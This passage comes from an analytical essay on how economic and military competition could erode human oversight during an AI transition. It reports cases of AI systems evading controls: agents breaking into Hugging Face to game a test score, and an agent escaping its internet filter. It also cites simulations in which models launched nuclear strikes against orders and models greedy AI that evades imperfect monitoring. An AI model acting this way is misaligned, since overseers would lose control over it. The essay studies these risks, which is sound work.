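A 10% disadvantage does little damage in thirty years, even with the higher response. Market selection alone would eliminate most oversight only if employing loan officers put a firm at a productivity disadvantage as large as the entire current gap between the best and worst plants. AI might eventually create gaps of that size. If a rival's software does in a second what takes a team a week, a twofold difference in productivity is a cautious estimate for that task, though not for the whole firm.

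The table also assumes the gap never closes. If 80% of it remains each year, the upper end of the usual range, a gap of 0.65 never adds up to more than 0.65 × (1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + …), or 3.25. Two thirds of that total comes in the first five years. If b is 0.1, the overseen share falls to about 88% after five years and only to 87% after thirty.

Whether the gap from oversight would fade like this depends on why it exists. Ordinary productivity advantages disappear when a talented manager leaves or rivals buy the same machines. The saving from having no loan officers lasts as long as one lender pays for officers and the other does not. It may disappear mainly because the lender with officers copies its rival and closes its review department.

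### Selection inside a firm

Competition also takes place inside firms. Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, treats a firm's routines as roughly analogous to genes and uses the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology, to separate two kinds of selection. In its simplest form, the change in the average of some trait is

change in average = (selection between firms) + (selection within firms)

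Each term on the right is the covariance between growth and the trait (how much they vary together), divided by average growth. The first term compares whole firms, while the second compares units within the same firm, such as branches, and averages the result over firms.

Suppose one lender makes 80% of its loans through branches with officers and another of equal size makes 20%, so the average is 50%. Over a year, the first lender stays the same size and the second grows by 10%. This alone lowers the average to about 48.6%. If the first lender also moves business to its cheaper branches, so that only 70% of its loans come from branches with officers, the average falls to about 43.8%. Competition between the lenders caused only 1.4 points of the 6.2-point drop.

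The lenders' market shares alone would not show most of this change, so weak selection between firms is only limited reassurance. A lender's head office can move money between branches in an afternoon, while its borrowers might take years to switch to a competitor. Harré adds terms for AI systems and for their interactions with people, since staff and software in the same firm may succeed for different reasons.

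### What protects a costly practice

Costly practices last longest where customers cannot easily switch suppliers. Concrete sets within hours, so builders have to buy it nearby. In *Market Structure and Productivity* (2004), Syverson found that areas with more construction, where builders have more suppliers to choose from, had more efficient concrete plants on average and fewer very inefficient ones. AI may reduce this protection in services, for example by letting a borrower's software agent compare every lender in the country when the borrower would otherwise have gone to the nearest branch.

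Tariffs and poor access to finance can have a similar effect. In *Does Management Matter?* (2013), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues gave randomly chosen large Indian textile plants free advice on basic management practices, such as recording defects and tracking stock. Productivity rose by 17% in the first year. The firms had survived for years without these practices. Tariffs limited foreign competition, and better-run firms struggled to expand because their owners did not trust managers from outside the family. If firms can miss such a large gain for years, a lender could also keep its officers for years after they stopped paying for themselves.

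Patient owners and subsidies are the outside resources that Friedman had in mind. How long they protect oversight depends on where the money comes from. Suppose officers cost a lender $40 million a year more than they save. A charitable foundation that owns the lender and earns $50 million a year on other investments can cover this loss indefinitely, so the length of the transition makes no difference. A founder who sets aside $200 million to cover the loss runs out after five years, ignoring interest. That is enough for a five-year transition but only the first five years of a thirty-year one.

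Even a permanent subsidy protects only the lender that receives it. If other lenders grow and the subsidised one does not, its officers still read the same number of files, but those files are a shrinking share of all lending. A state that wants to maintain the share of decisions under human oversight would have to increase the subsidy as the market grew.

### What exposes it

Firms with thin profit margins are less able to pay for human review. If officers cost 1.5% of revenue after subtracting the savings from mistakes they catch, a lender with a 20% margin still keeps 18.5%, but a payment company with a 1% margin would lose money from the first year. Selection could therefore remove human review from some industries however long the transition lasts, and have little effect on it in others.

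Easy entry is a greater threat because new firms have nobody to dismiss. An established lender that wants to replace its loan officers with software has to pay severance, rewrite its procedures and perhaps face a strike, while a new lender can build its business around the software from the start. US retail in the 1990s shows how much entry can matter. According to *Market Selection, Reallocation, and Restructuring in the U.S. Retail Trade Sector in the 1990s*, by Foster, Haltiwanger and C. J. Krizan (2006), nearly all of the growth in retail labour productivity came from more productive new shops replacing much less productive ones that closed.

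Entry can reduce oversight even if established lenders with officers grow exactly as fast as those without. Suppose new lenders, none of which employ officers, take 3% of the market each year from all existing lenders in proportion to size. The overseen share then falls by 3% of itself each year, from 90% to 77% after five years and 36% after thirty, so the length of the transition matters a great deal. The weak link between productivity and growth among established firms does not prevent this decline, because the decline does not depend on their relative growth.

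Recent evidence on AI is mixed on whether new firms displace established ones. The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, which invests in AI companies, estimated in its 2025 survey of business spending that start-ups earned almost two dollars from AI applications for every dollar that established software companies earned. But these start-ups sell AI tools in a new market, so they have not necessarily taken customers from banks or insurers that employ people to make decisions. Some of their tools help those people do their jobs.

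Among established companies, the larger ones seem to have gained most from AI. In *Artificial Intelligence, Firm Growth, and Product Innovation*, Tania Babina and colleagues (2024) studied American listed companies from 2010 to 2018, before today's language models. They measured AI investment by the share of employees with AI skills. Companies one standard deviation higher on this measure had roughly 20% more sales growth over the eight years, or about 2 percentage points a year. The relationship was strongest among companies that were already large.

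This 0.02 shows that an advantage from AI large enough to matter over thirty years can appear in company accounts, although it would have little effect over five. It is not a valid selection coefficient against human oversight, because the companies that invested in AI also increased their employment by a similar proportion and grew mainly by creating new products. Some of the extra employees may have been overseers.

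### AI that favours its own production

In the examples so far, firms choose whether to keep human oversight, and the AI does as its owners ask. In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, Ely and Szentes (2024) model a market in which the AI itself changes. Small errors in copying its code produce versions that spend too much on reproducing. Ely and Szentes ask whether firms that care only about profit would stop these versions from spreading.

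The economy has two inputs, machines and electricity, and each firm runs one machine. The supply of electricity is fixed. Output can be consumer goods or new machines, and every machine wears out after one use. People decide how much electricity to give a machine. Its software divides the output according to a single setting, h. The first h units go to building new machines with the same software, and the rest becomes consumer goods. The ideal setting is h = 1, where each machine replaces itself exactly once.

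If there are H machines and one unit of electricity, total output is F(H, 1), and people can consume

C = F(H, 1) − H

For example, let F be 4HE/(H + E), where E is electricity. Consumption is then highest with one unit of machines, which produces two units of output. One unit replaces the worn-out machines, and people consume the other. With three units of machines, output is three units, but all of it goes into replacement, leaving nothing for people to consume.

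When buyers can read the software, they and sellers can set a different price for each version. Suppose electricity and machines with h = 1 each have a price of 1, while machines that copy themselves too much sell for nothing. A firm that gives one unit of electricity to a machine with h = 1.2 gets 1.2 units of worthless machines and 0.8 units of consumer goods, but pays 1 for the electricity. The firm does better to leave the machine unplugged, so that version dies out.

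Transparency stops the greedy version from spreading here only because buyers act on what they see. In another equilibrium of the same model, buyers could pay the same price for every machine. Firms would then supply the greedy version with electricity, and it would spread. Ely and Szentes prove that a stable, efficient equilibrium exists when the software is transparent, but not that every efficient equilibrium is stable.

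When the software is a black box, all machines sell at one price, and greedy machines get as much electricity as the others. A greedy machine with h = 1.2 makes 1.2 copies of itself each generation, so after ten generations it has about six descendants, while an ordinary machine has one. The firm that runs the greedy machine loses nothing if the copies sell for as much as consumer goods. In the only stable equilibrium, machines make only machines and humans consume nothing.

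**When buyers can judge performance approximately.** Ely and Szentes consider this the most realistic case. The buyer sees the number of copies that a machine made, plus a random error between −a and a. A machine with h = 1 never produces a reading above 1 + a. In the worst case for a greedy machine, buyers scrap all its copies whenever the reading is higher than that. Its average number of surviving copies is then

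h·G(1 + a − h)

where G(x) is the probability that the error is no greater than x. At h = 1 this equals 1. When h rises slightly, the number of copies increases in direct proportion, but the chance of detection increases much more slowly because extreme errors are rare. A machine that is only slightly greedy can therefore always outgrow the ideal one, however accurate the readings are. Ely and Szentes conclude that anything short of perfect transparency leads to the same stable result as the black box, with no consumption at all.

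The proof does not establish how fast this happens. If small errors are the most likely and the probability of an error falls evenly to zero at −a and a, the formula gives the growth of the most successful greedy machine while such machines are still rare.

| Largest measurement error, a (illustration) | Extra copies made | Growth per generation | Generations to multiply a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
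| 0.5 | 19% | 10% | about 46 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.5% | about 930 |
| 0.01 | 0.01% | 0.005% | about 92,000 |

For small errors, growth is roughly a²/2, so measuring ten times as accurately makes the greedy version spread a hundred times more slowly. If a generation of AI lasts between three months and a year, as Lo and Zhao assume, 46 generations take about 12 to 46 years. That is too long to matter in most five-year transitions but could fit into a thirty-year one. If it took 930 generations, either transition would end before the problem became serious, unless a new generation of AI appeared every few days. The greedy version would spread faster if buyers did not scrap every suspicious machine.

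In this model, a longer transition allows more generations, but it also gives researchers more time to learn how to inspect AI systems. Halving the measurement error offsets about four times as many generations. The improvement has to come early, because better measurement later only slows the versions that have already spread.

In Ely and Szentes's model, people can unplug any machine, a minimal form of final authority. This does not protect them when they cannot tell which machine to unplug, which is a reason to keep people who can understand a system as well as stop it. But a firm that pays such people bears the whole cost and gets only a small part of the benefit, because the greedy machines do not reduce its own profits. Competition would therefore favour firms that inspect less.

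There are good reasons not to treat the zero-consumption result as a forecast. The model has no government, and its firms cannot rewrite the software. In reality, people would notice falling consumption long before it reached zero, even if no buyer could identify the machines responsible. Buyers could also combine the records of thousands of machines from the same developer, which would reveal a small bias that might not show in a single reading. Boudry and Friederich's comparison with dog breeding is reassuring here only if breeders can observe the trait they want, and Ely and Szentes show how a bias can be too small to notice.

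### A pause at a leading AI company

In September 2026, OpenAI, a leading AI developer, stopped work on its most capable models although its competitors did not have to do the same. The trouble had begun in the summer, when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. It had tightened its security at "great cost and delays to frontier research".

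Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that these measures were insufficient. On September 20, an agent in training found a gap in the filter that was supposed to keep it off the live internet, and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run. According to Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), it then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed that the gap was fixed and tested the system further. The pause ended on October 1.

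Eleven days is a small one-off loss, about 0.6% of a five-year transition and 0.1% of a thirty-year one. Repeated pauses would matter more. If a company that would otherwise double in size each year lost eleven days of growth annually while its rivals lost none, its logarithmic growth rate would fall by about 0.02, which would matter over thirty years but hardly over five.

Monitoring is a more regular cost. In August, OpenAI estimated that it adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the monitored models. Automated detectors check each piece of text a model produces and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. People are involved only at the end, when the system calls the safety, security and research teams about the most serious alerts. These teams are expected to stop the activity if they cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. Most of the expense is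 for the automated monitoring, and giving people the power to stop the work adds little to it. OpenAI said it would not charge customers for the extra computing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, so the cost would initially reduce its own profits.

The company was plainly concerned about competition. In the same August report, Anthropic said that it did not need to slow down. After the September pause, OpenAI argued for common rules in *People must remain in control of the future* (2026). *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI described the pause as a competitive disadvantage and warned that a developer that holds back alone can fall behind. According to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026), Altman, OpenAI's chief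 executive, had already said that a greater focus on safety would have a downside but was worth it to preserve confidence in American AI companies.

The case counts against the strongest version of the market-selection hypothesis, in which competition prevents a leading firm from delaying even briefly for safety. It is very weak evidence about longer delays. OpenAI had just suffered two public security failures, and a third might have hurt it more than the pause did, so pausing may have been the most profitable choice. Nobody can observe how fast it would have grown without the pause. Even if its market share fell over the following year, an unpopular product or a rival's invention could be the cause.

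## How strongly rivalry weeds out states

A lender that loses business to its rivals may close, but a state that loses a war may lose territory that no court will return. Rivalry between states might therefore remove human oversight even where markets do not. If an army requires an officer to approve every strike while its enemy's machines fire without human approval, the delay could do the army far more harm than losing a few borrowers does a lender.

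Selection works only if losers shrink or disappear, and states seldom do. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), Kenneth Waltz argued that no authority stands above states, so each has to protect itself, and those that do it badly suffer. But he noted that few states die, while many firms do, and in his account states change more through imitation than through elimination. Rivals watch which weapons and methods win and adopt them. After Prussia defeated France in 1871, for example, other countries copied its general staff and conscription system.

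### How often states die

In *State Death* (2007), the political scientist Tanisha Fazal counts a state as dead when it formally loses control of its foreign policy to another state. By this measure, 66 of the 207 states that existed at some time between 1816 and 2000 died, about three quarters of them violently. Violent deaths almost stopped after 1945. South Vietnam disappeared in 1975, and Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990 but held it for only seven months.

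Even the older death rate was low. About half of the states on a map of 1816 no longer exist. If all of these had disappeared by 1945, states died at roughly 0.5% a year, which removes 3% of them in five years and 15% in thirty. So even if only states with human oversight died, a thirty-year transition at that rate would eliminate about 15% of them.

Many states also died for reasons unrelated to how they made decisions. Fazal finds that buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were the most likely to die. Poland was one, and Russia, Prussia and Austria divided it among themselves in the eighteenth century. But Poland also had an extreme form of a harmful decision role, because any single member of its parliament could block all legislation. Foreign powers bribed members to do so, which helped to keep the Polish army small. Poland abolished this veto in 1791, and by 1795 its neighbours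 had taken the rest of the country.

Fazal attributes the fall in violent state deaths since 1945 largely to a norm against conquest that the United States supported, and warns that this protection depends on American power and preferences. Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine challenged the norm directly, since Vladimir Putin had said as early as 2008 that Ukraine was "not even a state" (Fazal 2022, *The Return of Conquest?*). In *Conquests Are Back* (2025), Fazal described the norm as crumbling.

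Other scholars doubt parts of this history. Dan Altman's *Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* finds that attackers kept pursuing conquest but turned from whole countries to small pieces of territory. Goettlich's *Territorial Integrity As an Etiquette of Thieves* (2025) questions whether the post-war order produced the norm. Nuclear weapons may also explain part of why conquest of whole countries declined. If states' protection from conquest does depend on American policy, it has six times as long to fail during a thirty-year transition as during a five-year one.

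Wars are irregular rounds of competition. Suppose a major war has a 2% chance of starting in any year. A five-year transition then has about a 10% chance of including one, and a thirty-year transition about 45%. If each such war halved the odds of military power being under human oversight, the average selection coefficient would be about 0.014 a year. In any actual history, the odds would stay the same until a war halved them, and decades could pass without one.

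### How the modern state displaced its rivals

European history is the best-known case of one form of government replacing others through competition. Charles Tilly argued in *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990) that rulers built tax offices, courts and permanent armies because they needed them to fight wars. The rulers who were best at raising money and soldiers absorbed their neighbours. In an earlier essay, Tilly counted about 500 more or less independent political units in Europe in 1500 and about 25 in 1900. The number fell by 95% over those 400 years, but only by about 0.75% a year, or 20% in thirty years.

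Hendrik Spruyt, in *The Sovereign State and Its Competitors* (1994), gives war a smaller role. When trade grew in the late Middle Ages, kingdoms such as France competed with Italian city-states and with leagues of trading towns such as the Hanseatic League. A king with final authority over a territory could standardise its coins and laws and keep his promises to other rulers, while Hanseatic towns could ignore agreements their league had signed. Rulers preferred to deal with states like their own, and other communities copied those states or joined them. This process was also slow, as the league held its last general assembly in 1669 and Venice stayed independent until 1797.

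If Spruyt is right, states compete partly on whether others can trust their promises. That could favour human oversight, because a foreign government may be more willing to sign a treaty with leaders who can stop their army. It could also favour machines, if advanced AI systems could prove that they will keep an agreement by showing each other their code. Assadi discusses this idea but doubts that it would work reliably for systems that resemble today's neural networks, which even their makers find hard to read.

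### Determinism at large scales

In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), Allan Dafoe uses the term *military–economic adaptationism* for the theory that economic and military competition forces societies onto certain technological paths. A society can refuse a useful weapon or machine, but others that accept it will grow richer or stronger and eventually displace that society or pressure it into accepting too. Dafoe adds that this determinism is apparent at large scales of time and space, while choices and local politics explain much more of what happens in one country over a few years.

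Japan experienced both weak and strong competition between states. Under the Tokugawa shoguns, the country was at peace and mostly closed to foreigners, and it did little to improve its firearms for about two hundred years. To someone in Japan in 1750, competition would have seemed to determine very little. Then American warships arrived in 1853, and within a generation Japan had a conscript army and a modern bureaucracy.

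Competitive pressure does not always lead a state to copy its rivals' practices. Haym and Motin (2025), in *Best Practices and Elite Belief*, ask why Meiji Japan modernised its state successfully while Qing China failed to, though both faced foreign threats. China lost a war to Japan in 1895 and its dynasty fell in 1912, but the country survived. A large state can go without a competitive practice for decades, with great harm to its people, and still have time to adopt it later.

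Thirty years is short by the standards of Dafoe's theory, which is a reason to expect that governments will still have real choices about human oversight during a transition. But the time competition takes to become decisive varies with how large the advantage is and how often rivals can use it. Steamships shortened Japan's isolation, and AI could shorten how long a state can safely lag behind its rivals.

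Competition may also push armies to hand other roles to AI before they replace the officer who approves a strike. *Engines of power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2023) argues that the deepest military effects of new technology come from general-purpose technologies such as the steam engine, electricity and the computer. These changed how armies produced, moved and communicated as well as how they fought. An army could keep an officer at every launcher while AI takes over the planning, supply and intelligence that determine what the officer sees.

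### Competition and the speed of adoption

In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad measured how rivalry affects how quickly countries adopt technology. They tracked twenty technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries from 1820 to 2008.

Their explanation starts with domestic politics. New technology threatens established firms, which lobby the government to block it. The government also wants to survive disputes with other states, and technology makes it stronger. In their model, two countries escalate a dispute only if they are close enough in strength for both to have a reasonable chance. Otherwise the weaker one backs down. Milner and Solstad define the competitiveness of the international system as

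τ = p/γ

where p is the chance that a country gets into a dispute and γ is how widely strength varies between countries. When τ rises, the government gains more from new technology. The firms that oppose it also fight it less hard, because they too would suffer if the country lost.

To test this, Milner and Solstad used an index of how concentrated military, industrial and demographic resources are among states. It equals 0 if all states have the same share and 1 if a single state has everything. When the index was one standard deviation lower, at 0.24 instead of 0.28, yearly growth in the use of new technologies per person rose from 4.26% to 5.6%. Over five years, this difference would raise use per person by about 7%, and over thirty years by about 50%. Changes in concentration also tended to come before changes in adoption.

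Sweden shows how rivalry could change a state's policy. Its parliament had rejected state funding for railways for more than twenty-five years when the Crimean War began in 1853. The war was far away, but it alarmed the Swedes, and supporters of railways began to compare railways to fortifications. Parliament soon approved the funding. By the early 1870s, railways took almost 15% of government revenue.

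The statistical link is weaker evidence than the number of observations suggests, because all countries share the same level of concentration in any year, so there are only 188 yearly values. Adopting technology also isn't the same as removing people from decisions, and a frightened government could buy AI quickly and still keep its officers. But the opposition that Milner and Solstad describe closely resembles that of the military lawyers, officers and voters who want a person to approve each strike, and a government that expects a war has more reason to overrule them.

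The finding suggests that long transitions have a further disadvantage. If AI progress is slow, more countries can catch up with the leaders, so power may become more evenly spread and competition fiercer. The yearly selection coefficient against oversight could then be higher, and selection would also have more years to act. In a fast transition, one or two states might get so far ahead that no others could challenge them.

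### Government policy on autonomous weapons

The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023, requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person does not have to approve each shot. A ship's captain who switches on a system that shoots down incoming missiles by itself can comply, since the captain has judged when and where to use it.

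China proposed a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons in a 2022 paper for United Nations talks in Geneva. It described these very narrowly, as weapons that are lethal, involve no person from start to finish, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that go beyond what people expect. Few generals would want such a weapon, so banning only these would do little to restrict China's army.

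In 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a treaty by 2026 to ban lethal weapons that work without human control. The General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further talks in December 2024. A year later, the United States joined Russia in opposing a similar resolution, which still received more than 150 votes. Most countries that support a treaty have no advanced autonomous weapons to give up. The talks in Geneva require consensus, so a single military power can block an agreement there.

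Governments give several reasons for keeping people involved. The laws of war require attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to weigh civilian deaths against military gain. A court can hold a commander responsible, but not a computer program. Commanders also want weapons to do what they order. The American directive's stated purpose is to reduce failures that could lead to unintended attacks.

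Some evidence suggests the last worry is reasonable. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes experiments in which language models played national leaders in simulated crises. All five models in one experiment escalated at first, some suddenly, and a few runs ended in nuclear strikes. In another experiment, which used twelve newer models, some launched nuclear weapons against their supervisor's orders. None of these models is recent, and a game may bring out behaviour that a real command system would not, so the experiments provide little evidence about how later models would perform.

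### The decision to launch nuclear weapons

Governments have made firmer promises about nuclear weapons. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a person "in the loop" for every action critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In its defence law for 2025, Congress made it policy that people must act to carry out such a decision. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

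Keeping these promises puts a state at little disadvantage as long as each side can retaliate after absorbing a first strike. A president whose missiles are hidden in submarines can wait an hour for better information and still be able to respond. The selection coefficient against human control of launch is then close to zero, and so is its cumulative effect over five years or thirty. If AI made submarines easy to find, waiting could mean losing them, and keeping the promises would put a state at a serious disadvantage.

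In the 1980s the Soviet Union kept people in the decision to launch nuclear weapons, even though it expected to have only minutes to respond to an American strike and feared that its leaders would be killed first. It built a system called Perimeter, which could pass launch authority to a few officers in a deep bunker if contact with the leadership was lost. According to David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009), the designers considered making the system fully automatic and decided against it.

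People can keep the decision to launch nuclear weapons and still lose control of the information behind it. Fujimoto and Benz describe an American programme to connect all of the armed forces' sensors and commanders, in which AI would sort and interpret incoming information. One of its priorities is to include nuclear command and control. A president would still give the order, but might have ten minutes to judge a warning that software had assembled from thousands of sensors. The 2022 promise covers informing the decision as well as executing it, so the United States would need people who can check the warning in that time.

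### Human approval in recent wars

In Ukraine, radio jamming has made continuous human control of drones less effective. Pilots steer attack drones by video, and jamming often cuts the link during the last few hundred metres. Both sides have therefore fitted drones with software that locks on to a target chosen by the pilot and completes the attack alone. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think tank, reported in 2025 that such software raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20% to 70–80%, roughly a fivefold increase.

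No lender gains that much by dismissing its loan officers. The military practice spread within months, mostly by imitation. But a person still chooses the target in most of these attacks. The pilot can no longer call off the attack in its last seconds, for example when a civilian appears.

Some weapons may have gone further. A UN panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used drones programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not establish that any of the drones had killed someone without a human order.

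The best-known evidence of shortened approval comes from Gaza. Yuval Abraham's *"Lavender"* (2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine based on accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers, described an AI system that marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. The officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the target was male, although they knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. The Israeli army denied this account and said analysts had to examine every target independently.

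One person spending 20 seconds on each name could approve all 37,000 in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days. If 10% of the names were wrong, that person would have approved about 3,700 mistakes. This would still qualify as full human oversight under a rule that counts approvals.

Selection does not explain this well. Hamas was not making decisions faster than Israel, and spending five minutes on a name would not have put Israel in danger of losing the war. According to the officers, commanders wanted more targets and accepted more errors to get them. Ukraine fits the theory of competitive pressure much better. If voters, allies or courts insisted, governments that shorten approval for convenience could reverse the change without losing to a rival.

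### Whether states need their citizens

Rivalry between states may also have protected people in the past. In the interview with Robert Wiblin, David Duvenaud argued that Western states have treated their citizens well over the last few centuries largely because the states needed them. Healthy, educated and loyal people made better workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Once AI removes that need, spending money on its people may even put a state at a competitive disadvantage.

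Some history fits the idea that states treat people better when they need them. Britain gave the vote to all adult men and many women in 1918, after a war in which it had depended on millions of them. But being needed does not guarantee good treatment, because it gives people bargaining power only if they can refuse to cooperate. Caribbean sugar planters could not have produced anything without enslaved workers, yet treated them terribly.

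States funded by oil are a better test, because they can collect money without depending on most people's work. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) found that oil wealth was associated with less democratic government. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) followed countries over much longer periods and found no such effect. In Equatorial Guinea, the ruling family grew very rich from oil while most people stayed poor. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreigners make up nearly nine tenths of the population and do most of the work, yet citizens receive generous benefits and migrant workers have few rights. The Gulf pattern is almost the reverse of what Duvenaud's argument predicts, although rulers may also pay citizens to prevent a revolt.

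Norway found its first large oil field in 1969, when its people already had elections, strong unions and independent courts. It has stayed democratic and spends its oil money mostly for the benefit of its people. Rights that people win while a state needs them can evidently last for decades after the state finds another source of income. This doesn't clearly favour either a short or a long transition. A short one would end while such institutions were still strong, while a long one would give people time to improve them but also give rulers time to weaken them. Norway is only a partial test because it still needs Norwegians as nurses, engineers and soldiers.

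### What could end the contest

A state that protects human oversight still has to compete with states that don't. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) considers a similar problem and concludes that only a *singleton*, a world order with a single independent decision-making power at the top, could control evolution in the long run.

Bostrom considers a future in which minds run on computers and can copy themselves. Minds that do nothing but work might then outgrow those that also enjoy friendship, music and games. A country could tax the first kind and subsidise the second. But selection would then act between countries, because those without the tax would produce more and gradually overwhelm the country that had it. Leaders who foresaw this might abolish the tax before any rival had overtaken them.

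A singleton has no outside rivals, so it could keep such a tax permanently. To protect human oversight, it could charge every organisation as much as the organisation saves by removing people from its decisions, which would reduce the selection coefficient to zero. Bostrom prefers taxes to a complete ban because they still allow the most valuable uses. A singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a stable alliance or a superintelligent machine, and such a machine could end human oversight by itself. Bostrom warns that creating a singleton might make an oppressive regime global and permanent.

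Assadi considers more ways out. An *evolutionary future* is one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. World government, strong multilateral coordination or strong defensive advantage could each prevent it. If it is certain to happen without them, its probability is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

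Someone who gives each condition an even chance of holding if the earlier ones fail would put the chance that they all fail at 12.5%. To get below 1%, they would have to think each condition nearly 80% likely. These figures leave aside the chance that people die out or AI seizes power first.

Assadi considers the very long run, but human oversight needs one of these conditions to hold before people lose their roles. Competition can also change what decision-makers want, so those who finally agree to stop it may no longer care much about having people in charge.

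States could create a **world government** by agreement, or one state could conquer the rest. Assadi notes that the industrial revolution took Britain from about 1% of world output to about 15%, and that a similar jump might take a country from 15% to 95%. By the odds formula, going from 15% to 95% would require a growth advantage of 0.94 a year over five years, or 0.16 a year over thirty. Conquest seems more likely in a short transition, despite the larger advantage required, because thirty years would give rivals time to copy the leader's technology or unite against it. Even an overwhelming economic lead might not be enough to conquer a state with nuclear weapons, which give North Korea far more influence than its economy would.

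States take longer to unite by agreement. Six European countries signed their first treaty to share control of coal and steel in 1951. Some members of the union that grew out of it began sharing a currency in 1999, and the members still have separate armies. A voluntary world government would have a better chance of forming in a thirty-year transition than in a five-year one, but the chance would probably still not be good.

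The danger is global tyranny. Assadi cites the economist Bryan Caplan's argument that a worldwide totalitarian state could be unusually stable. Its subjects would have no freer country to compare it with, and its rulers could let the economy stagnate without falling behind a rival. If AI also did the work of soldiers and police, the rulers would hardly need their subjects' cooperation, so human control could mean control by only a few dozen people.

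**Strong multilateral coordination.** States have sometimes solved shared problems without a world government, as when they agreed to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Assadi explains that even rational rivals may fail to agree because they have private information about their own strength or are unable to commit to keeping a deal. For example, if two countries agree that one would have a 60% chance of winning a war and give it 60% of a disputed territory, nothing stops that country from later using its larger share to demand the rest.

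Governments could put money in a joint account and lose it if they broke an agreement, or build machines together to enforce one. But partners can sabotage shared machines. In a 2015 programming contest about checking nuclear warheads, the winner wrote inspection software that looked legitimate but would have accepted fakes.

Human control of weapons is especially hard to check. Fujimoto and Benz recall that inspectors once had to distinguish a Soviet missile banned by treaty from a permitted one that looked the same from outside, which they did by measuring neutrons from the warheads. AI has no comparable physical signature. The same drone can wait for a person's approval or attack without it, depending on a software setting that its owner can change after inspectors leave.

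A longer transition would give researchers more time to develop better checks, and Fujimoto and Benz point out that rapid progress can make an agreement obsolete while diplomats are still negotiating it. But a longer transition needs agreements that last longer. The treaty limiting missile defences was in force for 30 years, the one banning intermediate-range missiles for 31, and New START, which limited American and Russian warheads, for 15, until it expired in February 2026. Any of these would have covered a five-year transition, but New START would have expired halfway through a thirty-year one.

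A larger number of powerful states would probably also have to sign a promise to keep human approval. Milner and Solstad note that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to limit the spread of nuclear technology, which is easier for two dominant powers than for ten. If one party cheats, those that comply may discover it only when they start losing a war.

**Strong defensive advantage.** If defence is much easier than attack, a state can ignore its rivals. Assadi gives the example of the Andaman Islanders, who could keep hunting and gathering because farmers had no ships that could reach them. Nuclear weapons give some states similar protection today. An attacker would hesitate to invade a nuclear power even if its officers took too long to approve drone strikes.

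Nobody knows whether more time would favour defence. Governments could use it to protect their computer networks and build better defences against drones, but others could use it to develop ways to find submarines, which would help attackers. Assadi mentions a strategy in which a group competes hard at first and turns to its real values once it is safe. This would be risky for human oversight, because a state that dismissed its officers to get through the dangerous years might have nobody left who knew how to do their jobs.

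Strong defences would also protect governments that abuse their own people, since nobody outside could force them to stop. A state can also be safe from conquest and still lose influence. Bostrom distinguishes between being driven to extinction and holding an ever smaller share of the world's wealth. If a country's economy kept growing more slowly than the rest, its citizens could still govern themselves, but they would have less and less say over the AI systems built elsewhere.

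## Rare failures that favour those who keep oversight

Human oversight can work like fire insurance, which costs money every year and pays out only after a fire. Suppose most lenders use the same scoring system, and an update makes it approve thousands of loans that borrowers will never repay. Lenders with loan officers notice within days and go back to judging applications by hand. The others keep lending until borrowers default, and then lose most of their business. Keeping loan officers can therefore be an advantage overall, even if they were an unnecessary expense for decades before the failure.

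### Insurance over five years and thirty

Let s₀ be the growth gap against oversight in an ordinary year, p the yearly chance of a severe failure, and K the factor by which a failure raises the odds of business being under oversight. The average yearly selection coefficient is then

s = s₀ − p·ln K

If a failure destroys 80% of the business of lenders without officers and doesn't harm lenders with them, K is 5 and ln K is about 1.6. With a 2% yearly chance of failure, p·ln K is about 0.032. If officers slow a lender's yearly growth in ordinary years by less than that, selection favours oversight on average, and a longer transition helps oversight.

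But few actual transitions would look like the average. At a 2% yearly chance, the figure also used for major wars, at least one failure occurs in about 10% of five-year transitions (1 − 0.98^5) and 45% of thirty-year ones (1 − 0.98^30).

| Gap in ordinary years (illustration) | Transition | Overseen share with no failure, from 90% | With one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5 years | 89% | 98% |
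| 0.02 | 30 years | 83% | 96% |
| 0.10 | 5 years | 85% | 96% |
| 0.10 | 30 years | 31% | 69% |

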